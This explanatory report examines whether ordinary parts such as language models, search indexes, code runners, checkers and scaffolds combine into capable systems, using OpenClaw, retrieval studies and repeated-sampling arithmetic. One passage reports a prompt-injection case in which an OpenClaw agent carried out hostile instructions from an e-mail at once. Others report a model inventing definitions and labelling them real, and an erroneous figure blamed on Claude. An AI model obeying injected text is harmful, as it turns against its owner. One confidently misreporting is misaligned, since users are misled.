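# Can ordinary AI components combine into highly capable systems?

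## What does the claim say, and what are the ordinary components?

A composed AI system uses several interacting components to do a task. One of them is usually a language model, a trained network that takes text and produces text. The others are mostly conventional software, such as a search index, a database or a program that runs code. Engineers, security researchers and writers on general intelligence have all argued, in different terms, that such a system can do things none of its components can do alone. The claim has no single founding text. If they are right, people can make AI more capable without improving the models, and a law that covers only individual models may leave out the systems people build around them.

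OpenClaw, a free program that spread very fast in early 2026, is a convenient example. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project. It turns a language model into a personal assistant that the owner reaches through chat apps. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions people who use it to send e-mail, summarize their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that by mid-February 2026, less than three months after the first commit (a saved change to the code), the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

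Nearly all of the components are ordinary. *Four Things OpenClaw Got Right*, a blog post by deadneurons, describes them. The program gives the model a command line, a text interface for running other programs, so it can fetch a web page or convert a video with tools written long ago. Its memory is a folder of plain text files, with one describing the owner, another setting out how the agent should behave, and dated logs of past sessions. Every 30 minutes, a timer wakes the model to go through a short checklist, which includes whether there is urgent unread mail and whether anything starts in the next two hours. If nothing needs attention, the owner gets no message. Adapters connect the agent to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services.

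The model itself comes from elsewhere. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults and names five other developers whose models also work. OpenClaw itself is therefore a scaffold (or harness), the ordinary software around a model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and controls what happens next. The whole system's capabilities vary with the model the owner chooses.

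### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that ordinary components combine into highly capable systems may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. Composed systems outperform their parts.
2. Systems assembled from widely available parts can already have serious effects.
3. Assembly alone, without better models, could reach general or catastrophic capability.

A very small case is enough to support version 1. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a language model that cannot reliably count the letter "r" in a string of text. When asked for a program that does the counting, the same model writes one line of correct code. Combined with something to run that code, the model can solve a problem it could not solve alone. Brooker concedes that the example is trivial and that a better model could count unaided, though at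 something like a million times the cost per example. Version 1 is therefore hard to dispute as a claim about cost, but as a claim about ability it holds, in cases like this one, only until a model arrives that no longer needs the help. Brooker does think that some other tasks will stay out of reach of any language model working alone.

Version 2 is about effects, and a mediocre agent with broad access can do more damage than a brilliant one with no access. Kesha Williams, in a March 2026 commentary for the technology publisher O'Reilly, reports that security researchers found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the open internet, more than 15,000 of which would let a stranger run programs on the owner's machine. Researchers also found over 800 malicious add-ons in the project's public directory. The danger came from what owners had connected, including mail passwords, browser cookies and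 files.

Suppose that all training of new models stopped tonight, but developers could still write better scaffolds, add tools and run as many copies as they could pay for. Version 3 concerns whether that would be enough to reach general intelligence, or the ability to cause a catastrophe. Successes under version 1 do not settle this, because a combination can outperform its parts and then stop improving. A verdict on any one system does not settle it either, because further assembly might achieve more. For example, when press reports likened Moltbook, a social network on which OpenClaw agents post to each other, to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, *Agents Unleashed* replied that agents were not "anywhere close", but that judgement applied to the assemblies of early 2026.

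### The components

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the components into models, which predict, generate or classify; algorithms, which follow fixed rules to route requests, evaluate outputs and combine results; and tools, which supply outside capabilities. The table describes the most common components by their inputs and outputs.

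| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text: instructions, a question, earlier results | Text: an answer, or a request to use a tool |
| Search index | A query | The stored items that match it best |
| Database | A precise request, such as all unpaid invoices from March | The exact records that meet it |
| Code runner | A program | Whatever the program prints, or an error message |
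| Checker | A proposed answer | A pass or a fail, sometimes with a reason |
| Scaffold | The user's request and the outputs of the other components | The next input for the model, or the final reply |

A search index may match words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Retrieval means finding stored items this way and passing them to a model.

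The checker is perhaps the least familiar component. Brooker describes a commercial one, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first extracts the rules from a set of documents, such as a company's leave policy. It also extracts the factual statements from another model's answer to an employee. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether the statements fit the rules. The solver handles the logic because current language models do this less dependably. The guarantee covers only the solver's step, so if the language model misreads the policy, the solver will check the answer against the wrong rules.

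### One task, turn by turn

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) breaks OpenClaw's version of the loop into observation, reasoning, action and an update to memory. A domestic example makes this less abstract. Jay Goldberg, a Wall Street analyst with three children, gets about ten e-mails a week that he dreads reading, as Vanian reported in *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026), and would love an agent to tell him when he has to collect the children early from school. Suppose a parent sends an agent that question by WhatsApp and asks it to put any early finish in the calendar. The run might go like this:

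1. The scaffold puts together one long text containing its standing instructions, the memory files, a list of the available tools and the parent's message. The model returns a request to search the mailbox for anything the school has sent since Monday.
2. The scaffold runs the search, adds the three subject lines it found to the text, and sends the whole text back. The model returns a request to open the message about Thursday.
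3. The scaffold opens the message and adds its contents, which include the news that lessons end at 12:30. The model asks for Thursday's calendar.
4. The scaffold adds the calendar, which has a meeting from noon to one. The model asks for a new entry at 12:30.
5. The scaffold creates the entry and adds a confirmation. This time the model returns a sentence for the parent, giving the time and pointing out the clash with the meeting. The output contains no tool request, so the scaffold treats it as final, forwards it to WhatsApp, writes a line in the memory file and stops.

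The model ran five times and produced only text. The scaffold acted on that text, so the model never accessed the mailbox or calendar directly. Nothing persisted inside the model between runs, which were connected only by the text that grew with each one.

This arrangement is vulnerable because the school's e-mail enters the same stream of text as the parent's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell a fact in a message from an order. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) describes how the researcher Matvey Kukuy sent an OpenClaw agent an e-mail containing hostile instructions, which the agent carried out at once. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

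Sending everything again on each turn also costs money. Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* puts the fixed part of the text at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token). It estimates that e-mail, calendar and light research cost roughly $400 a month on the model Claude Opus 4.5, or about $70 if the owner sends simple work to cheaper models wherever possible. Much of the skill in building such systems therefore lies in using the expensive model as little as possible. According to deadneurons, a chain of five small conventional programs costs about a tenth of a cent to run, while the same five steps cost 15 to 50 cents if the data passes through a mid-priced model each time. Once the model has found the right commands, the owner can save them as a script and run that job without the model. Such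 estimates need some care, though. deadneurons also prices the 48 daily wake-up checks at half a cent in total, which at the quoted rate pays for only about 200 tokens per check, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that Leonis Newsletter gives for the fixed text alone.

### Compound AI systems

Engineers call such a combination a compound AI system. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues define it as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which can include several calls to the same model, retrievers and outside tools. They first published the piece on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog in early 2024, when GPT-4 was their example of the largest models. They observed that the best published results increasingly came from compound systems and predicted, for four reasons, that this would continue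 as models improved.

"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" argues that improving a system's design can cost less than training a better model. In its example, the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but a system that draws many attempts from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. These figures are hypothetical, but the example is based on a real system, Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, filtered them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants. Another reason to build systems is that a model's knowledge stops at its training data, while a system can look things up and limit each user to the files they may see. Systems are also easier to control, since a developer can filter outputs or attach citations. And a model has a fixed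 quality and price, but applications have different needs. Code suggestions have to be nearly free, while many people would gladly pay a few dollars instead of a few cents for a correct legal opinion.

All four hold up as reasons to build systems, but they mainly support version 1 and have little bearing on the others. Zaharia and colleagues saw no clear end to scaling models, so they were not predicting what assembly could do with models frozen. They also had some stake in the matter, since they refer to colleagues at Databricks, and the post mentions that company's products for building such systems. More importantly, some of their examples were not built from off-the-shelf parts. AlphaCode 2 and the geometry system AlphaGeometry both relied on language models that Google had trained further for the job. Medprompt is a better fit. It combined plain GPT-4 with a search for similar solved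 examples and a vote over several answers, and it beat specialized medical models that used simpler prompts.

A well-known counterargument comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* holds that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that build in human ideas about how to think. This suggests that scaffolds are a stopgap. Brooker replies that a code runner or a solver gives a model a more efficient way to compute without building in anything about how people think. That seems right for tools, but it is less convincing for scaffolds in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance, because that order is the sort of human idea Sutton had in mind. Zaharia and colleagues left open whether ordinary code or a model should control the steps, and OpenClaw leaves most of the choice of steps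 to the model.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) keeps the 2024 definition but notes that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs". *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) instead defines such systems by their purpose of handling complex tasks that a language model can't handle alone. That definition is awkward for testing version 1 because it assumes the expected advantage. The 2024 definition is safer because it allows a composed system to be worse than the model inside it.

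### Was anything in OpenClaw new?

Several experts saw very little new in OpenClaw. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, likened it to AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. AutoGPT was a sensation for a few weeks, then lost its users because it got stuck, made things up and ran up bills. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told Marcus that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences". Williams, who likes OpenClaw and runs it, agrees that its parts are not new: developers had been building persistent memory for years, timers that start jobs on a schedule are decades old, and the messaging services publish instructions for connecting to them. Binns points out that software has run power grids and traded shares for decades, and thinks the novelty is the range of tasks one system now automates.

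This is a fair complaint about originality, but it doesn't refute the claim about ordinary components, which is precisely that old parts can make a new whole. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, was more generous. Willison's *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (2026) reports that he called programs of this kind a new layer on top of agents that adds scheduling and persistence. Marcus expected OpenClaw to have only slightly more staying power than AutoGPT, but it has lasted better than he predicted. The project was still issuing major updates in late summer, when InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covered changes to its memory, plugins and security.

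OpenClaw lasted when AutoGPT had not, and Williams and Leonis Newsletter both attribute this to better models. They say Steinberger combined familiar parts just as a model became able to carry out a plan of many steps and recover from its own errors. Leonis Newsletter credits Claude Opus 4.5 in particular. The dates fit this explanation closely. Anthropic released that model on November 24, 2025, according to Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, and OpenClaw's first commit came the next day. Meanwhile, people were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for chores such as tidying folders and tagging photos, which suggests that the new ability was not unique to OpenClaw's scaffold.

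None of this is a controlled comparison, because the tools, the access to the owner's machine and the convenience of a chat app all changed along with the model between AutoGPT and OpenClaw. The closest thing to a test is to keep OpenClaw and swap the model. Leonis Newsletter tried this and found that Kimi and MiniMax, two cheaper Chinese models, often broke down on complex work despite seeming about as intelligent as Opus in other respects. Its writers, who mostly invest in AI start-ups, based this on two weeks of use and gave no figures. The consultant David Hendrickson, however, told Vanian that developers were moving to Chinese models because these were good enough and cheaper to run. Both accounts may be true if they describe different tasks.

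The scaffold also took little effort to reproduce. Vanian describes an Israeli developer, Gavriel Cohen, who disliked OpenClaw's security and built a replacement called NanoClaw within days, with Claude Code's help. Its core is about 4,000 lines of code. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher quoted in IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, says OpenClaw's success challenges the idea that one company must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security for the agent to work. That may be true of everything except the model, which nobody in these accounts built themselves. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Vanian that models are becoming the engine and the agent framework the car.

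Much of the disagreement is about what "ordinary" means. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, is ordinary in that anyone with a credit card can use it; Leonis Newsletter gives the price of Opus 4.5 as about $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But such a model is hard to make, and its owner can restrict its use. Anthropic, for example, has limited the use of its consumer subscriptions through outside scaffolds like OpenClaw. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is much more ordinary, because no company can cut off people who already have a copy.

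Version 1 holds under either reading. The implications of Version 2 depend on the model, because a supplier can refuse to serve a harmful system that needs a frontier model, but no supplier can cut off one that runs on downloaded weights. Version 3 is meaningful only if the model stays fixed, because gains from installing newer models are evidence about the models. A report that "ordinary parts" achieved something is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the date.

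## What can retrieval and embedding search add to a system?

Retrieval is a good component to test first, because an experimenter can switch it off without changing the model and measure how much worse the whole system performs. The effect varies widely. Removing the search tool barely affects one strong theorem-proving system on school competition problems, but removing retrieval from another system cuts its success rate on a harder task in formal mathematics from above 40% to zero.

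### How embedding search works

Traditional search engines match words. A standard formula called BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query, with more weight for rare words, so someone who types "glasses" won't find a page that only mentions "spectacles". Embedding search gets round this by comparing embeddings instead of words. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, describe a large example called CompactDS, which covers web pages, books, academic papers and question-and-answer forums. It works like this:

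1. Software splits 639 million documents into 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words.
2. An encoder, a neural network that outputs embeddings, turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers.
3. The system stores the lists in an index. Uncompressed, they would fill more than 5 terabytes of memory, so the index holds compressed versions, grouped by similarity, in 456 gigabytes.
4. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into 768 numbers too.
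5. The index picks out some hundreds of passages whose numbers are close to the query's, and a second, better encoder scores those candidates more exactly.
6. The scaffold puts the best three or ten passages in front of the question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer.

The first three steps happen once, in advance. The search itself takes less than a second.

Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity. A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the cosine depends on the angle between two arrows. For a query q and a passage p:

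cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so that a passage gains nothing from having large numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Take the query (2, 1, 0) and two passages, (4, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 3):

- (2×4 + 1×2 + 0×1) / (√5 × √21) = 10 / 10.25 ≈ 0.98
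- (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×3) / (√5 × √10) = 1 / 7.07 ≈ 0.14

The search returns (4, 2, 1) first. CompactDS ranks by the numerator alone, which gives the same order when all the passage vectors have the same length.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

A searcher can also add and subtract embeddings, and so ask for things that are awkward to put into words. Scry, a search tool that appeared in late 2025, encourages its users to do this. It covers scientific preprints, the technology site Hacker News and the forum of the effective altruism movement, among other sources. *Announcing Scry* gives the example of someone who wants posts about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to that movement, but not posts that sound guilty about it. Posts that merely discuss guilt are welcome. The query is:

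FTX_controversy − (guilt_tone − guilt_topic)

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about FTX, how much it discusses guilt and how guilty it sounds. Then guilt_tone might be (0, 1, 1), since people who sound guilty usually also mention guilt, and guilt_topic would be (0, 1, 0). The subtraction in the brackets leaves (0, 0, 1), which is the tone alone. Subtracting that from FTX, at (1, 0, 0), gives the query (1, 0, −1). A detached analysis of who was to blame, at (1, 1, 0), scores 0.5 against this query, and a confession, at (1, 1, 1), scores 0. A plain FTX query would have scored them 0.71 and 0.58, a much smaller gap. Real embeddings have no labelled positions like these, and a tone may not correspond to one clean direction, so such queries take some trial and error.

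According to its developer, Scry had a little over 23 million embeddings at launch. By September 2026, the developer put the collection at 500 terabytes of uncompressed material and 10 billion embeddings of 2,048 numbers each. At two bytes per number, those 10 billion embeddings take up about 41 terabytes.

Scry combines a language model, a database and embedding search. The user asks a question in ordinary English, and a language model such as Claude translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database applies the exact conditions, such as selecting posts with more than 100 votes and sorting them by date, and the embeddings handle the vague ones by ranking posts by similarity. One suggested question is who changed sides more than once during the FTX crisis. No keyword would find those people, and a person could answer only by reading thousands of posts. Ranking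 by similarity can also help match an anonymous account to someone's signed writing.

### When finding amounts to discovering

Search can uncover things that nobody yet knows, as the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). If one paper shows that A causes B, another shows that B causes C, and nobody has read both, then the two papers together imply a link from A to C that nobody knows about.

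Swanson's real case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and over-reactive vessels. Another group reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes vessels. There were a few dozen papers in each group, and neither group referred to the other. Swanson used only database searches and a lot of reading to propose that fish oil might help. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Among those who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack during a cold test that had triggered one before treatment, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. The trial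 was small, but it supports part of Swanson's hypothesis.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues automated something similar in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They trained word embeddings on 3.3 million abstracts, without giving the program any chemistry, and then ranked materials by the cosine similarity of their names to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some compounds that no abstract had described as thermoelectric ranked high on the list. To test the method, the team used only abstracts published up to various past years and checked which materials researchers went on to study. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. Using abstracts up to 2008, the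 method ranked CuGaTe₂ in the top five, and researchers reported it as a good thermoelectric in 2012.

The eightfold figure measures what scientists chose to study, not what works, so embeddings could do well on such a test by following research trends. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans gave a similar method information about which researchers had worked on which topics. Its predictions of later discoveries became up to 400% more precise, so a good part of what such tests measure is probably who will study what. Tshitoyan and colleagues did have some evidence about the materials themselves. Their ten best unstudied candidates had an average power factor, a measure of electrical performance, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics, though this came from physics calculations rather than laboratory measurements.

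Retrieval can find published solutions to problems that are still listed as open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by Paul Erdős. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which named a paper containing the solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

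Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom personally doesn't know of a solution, The Decoder reports. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, concluded that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet.

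That criticism of the announcement is fair, but it undervalues the search. Bloom was as likely as anyone to know these papers, and he had missed them. Howlett reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through literature search. Some of the proofs never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settles problem 1089, although the paper's author didn't realise this. The case is close to the situation Swanson described, and matching words would be unlikely to uncover such a remark. The result depended partly on the model, since recognising that a remark answers a differently worded question takes mathematical understanding as well as a good index.

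It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a system found an answer or worked it out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution towards recombining known results in ways that count as proper research. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives an example from biology. Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure about immune cells, and the model proposed a follow-up experiment and predicted its outcome exactly. But Unutmaz's group had already described that experiment in a preprint, so Unutmaz warns that the model may have known the result.

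AI has since gone well beyond literature search. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Even this proof depended on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

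### What happens when the search tool is gone

The older hope for retrieval was that a database could replace part of the model. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) reasoned that bigger models benefit from both doing more computation and memorizing more text, and they tried to move the memorizing into a database. Their system, RETRO, splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar ones among roughly 2 trillion stored tokens, then uses these and the text that followed them in the original documents to predict what comes next. On the Pile, a standard text collection for testing prediction, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 despite having one twenty-fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The benefit of retrieval was comparable to making the model ten times larger, and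 held steady from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

RETRO only partly supports the claim that ordinary components can combine into highly capable systems. The team built connections to the database into the network and trained it to use them, which is more than adding a search engine to a finished model. Copying can also improve text prediction, and Borgeaud and colleagues found that some of the gain came from stored passages that overlapped with the test data.

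CompactDS is a fairer test because its model, Meta's small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, had no special training for the task. Earlier researchers had mostly found that retrieval helps with factual questions but doesn't help with reasoning, or even harms it. Lyu and colleagues suspected that this was because many of the document stores contained only Wikipedia. They ran an ablation, testing the model with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised its score by a third on MMLU Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, and by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The team had first deleted stored paragraphs that closely resembled the test questions, though worked solutions to similar problems could have remained.

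The results were much less clear on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Scores in physics and chemistry rose by about three points, from a level barely above guessing. In biology, retrieving ten passages made no difference, and retrieving three lowered the score from 47.4% to 39.7%. The test has only 448 questions, so some of this may be noise.

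Theorem proving makes it easier to see what search contributes. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines four components to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, plans the proofs. A smaller model specializes in writing Lean, a proof checker accepts or rejects the result, and a search tool searches Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics. The search tool is ordinary, using a free encoder and ranking plain-language descriptions of theorems by cosine similarity.

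Hilbert first gives the specialist four tries at a problem. If they all fail, Gemini writes five search queries, receives five results for each and keeps the useful ones. It then drafts a proof with gaps. The system tries to fill each gap separately and splits any it can't fill into smaller ones. Hilbert solved all but two of 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of school competition mathematics. Without the search tool, it failed on about three more. Removing search had a larger effect on token use. On problems that needed splitting, Gemini's average rose from 2.3 million tokens to 4.0 million, partly because proofs failed when the model got the names of theorems wrong. With a weaker specialist, search reduced token use by only about a tenth.

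Changing the general model mattered far more. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced Gemini, Hilbert's score on miniF2F fell from 99.2% to 90.8%, and the number of problems it solved on PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems, fell from 462 to 88. Varambally and colleagues didn't run PutnamBench without the search tool, so their ablation covers only problems the system could nearly always solve anyway.

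*Aria* (2025) translates mathematical statements into Lean, which requires it to use definitions that exist in Mathlib. Without search, its accuracy fell moderately on FATE-X, where the model could partly compensate by criticizing its own drafts. On a harder set of conjectures, its accuracy fell to zero because the model invented definitions, confidently labeled them as real, and produced code that Lean could not compile.

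| System | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and CompactDS (ten passages) | MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and CompactDS (ten passages) | MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and CompactDS (ten passages) | GPQA biology | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Hilbert | miniF2F | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Aria | FATE-X | 61% | 69% |
| Aria | Conjectures | 0% | 42.9% |

These results fit the view that retrieval mostly makes up for gaps in a model's memory. A small model has many more of these gaps than a strong model working on familiar mathematics. But if a task requires an exact name or definition that the model doesn't know, the model can't work it out by reasoning. If this view is right, retrieval should help less on any fixed test as models improve, and it should remain useful longest for material that is obscure, private or newer than the model.

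### What embedding search misses

A single embedding has to squeeze a whole passage into a list of fixed length. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how long the list must be if users may ask for any combination of documents. Suppose that a collection has n documents, that every group of k documents is the right answer to some query, and that right answers must outscore all others by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d (the length of the list) must then satisfy

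d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The proof is about crowding. Two queries with different right answers must point in noticeably different directions, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many of those. Take γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, yet the formula requires only 12 dimensions for them. Groups of 1,000 require at least 3,296. Groups of 1,000 from a billion documents require 6,177, more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in research use.

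They also built a trivial-looking test set called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 invented profiles of people's likes and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 profiles, paired in almost every possible way. The best single-vector model, Promptriever, placed only 18.9% of the right answers among its first 100 results, and Google's Gemini embeddings placed 10.0%. BM25, the old word-matching formula, reached 93.6%, and a multi-vector model, which keeps several vectors for each text, reached 54.8%.

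The theorem doesn't explain these scores, however, because pairs need few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, they fitted a version with only the 46 relevant profiles into 12 dimensions. Real encoders with thousands of dimensions still failed on that version. The theorem also depends on the required gap in scores. With unlimited precision, about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Even when a gap is required, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that nearly the best possible gap can be achieved with a number of dimensions proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of documents. Going from a million documents to a billion multiplies that logarithm by only 1.5.

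The encoder seems to be the bigger problem. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) froze the document vectors in 20 datasets and computed the best query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. Actual encoders rarely found half and often found less than a quarter. After extra training on part of LIMIT, one encoder had learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the answers to new ones. A multi-vector model with the same kind of training found 99.8%.

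The number of dimensions in an embedding can still be an obstacle for some queries. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size suffice. This is compatible with Bangachev and colleagues' result, in which the dimension grows with both the number of right answers and the logarithm of the collection's size.

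Builders can avoid much of this problem by combining methods, since the methods fail in different cases. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25 lost almost 90% of its score and fell behind most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 profiles at once, answered all the original queries correctly, but it isn't practical for a large model to read a billion documents for each question. Systems usually compromise by using searches that need little compute to collect candidates, which a model then reads. This fails when the right document isn't among the candidates, and Wikum and colleagues found that single-vector search stayed below its theoretical ceiling even with 100 results.

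Misleading matches are a separate problem. As a collection grows, more passages lie close to any query by accident, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that these false positives accumulate faster in embedding search than in search with sparse, word-like representations. Similar passages can also contradict each other. A trial that found fish oil effective and a trial that found it useless use nearly the same vocabulary, so their embeddings are likely to be close, and the model has to distinguish the two findings.

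The component that writes the query can go wrong too. When someone asked how well the effective altruism forum represents the movement, a Scry analysis put the vote-weighted share of posts about AI at 99%. A reader objected that none of the four most popular posts was about AI. The developer checked, found that the data were sound, and blamed an error by Claude. Someone who didn't know the forum might well have believed the figure.

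Finally, search returns only what people have recorded and indexed, so it can't find failed experiments that nobody wrote up. An academic who tried using Scry to find experts got some interesting leads but thought its narrow range of sources limited its usefulness.

But the record is often larger than experts suppose. For a challenge called First Proof, 11 leading mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished work. Howlett describes how a solution to Martin Hairer's problem soon surfaced online. Hairer had forgotten about a partial proof on an old version of his website, which the Wayback Machine had archived.

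If nobody has published a solution to a math problem, a better index can at most find useful pieces, and another component has to produce the proof. In August 2026, after months of AI-assisted searching, Bloom's website still listed 652 Erdős problems as open. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to settle them with a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled 3%, and the other four settled none.

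## How far can a system get by generating many attempts and checking them?

The component that produces answers can be wrong most of the time, as long as another component catches its mistakes. A scaffold can therefore send the same problem to a model many times. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A checker tests each answer, and the scaffold returns the first one that passes.

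In the evolutionary version of this loop, the scaffold stores each attempt with its score, then prompts the model with a few of the better ones to produce an improvement. This works best with a graded score, because the pass or fail result that is enough for plain repetition gives the scaffold no way to rank two imperfect attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one of them is correct, is therefore

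coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 1%) and makes 250 attempts (k = 250), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^250, or about 8%. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore about 92%. If the checker makes no mistakes, the whole system also solves the problem about 92% of the time.

Now suppose that the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, and the checker lets through 198 of the wrong ones. That makes 298 accepted answers, of which only about one in three is right. Further attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If f is the rate of false acceptance, the share of accepted answers that are right is

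p / (p + f(1 − p))

A better model raises this share a lot, to 93% at p = 20% with the same checker. Adding a second checker also helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would pass only about 4 of the 198 wrong answers, and 96% of the remaining answers would be right. That independence is hard to achieve, because two sets of tests written by the same programmer will tend to miss the same cases.

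### What 10,000 attempts achieved

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source software. The other tests in the table are CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and MATH, a set of competition math problems.

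| Model | Test | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
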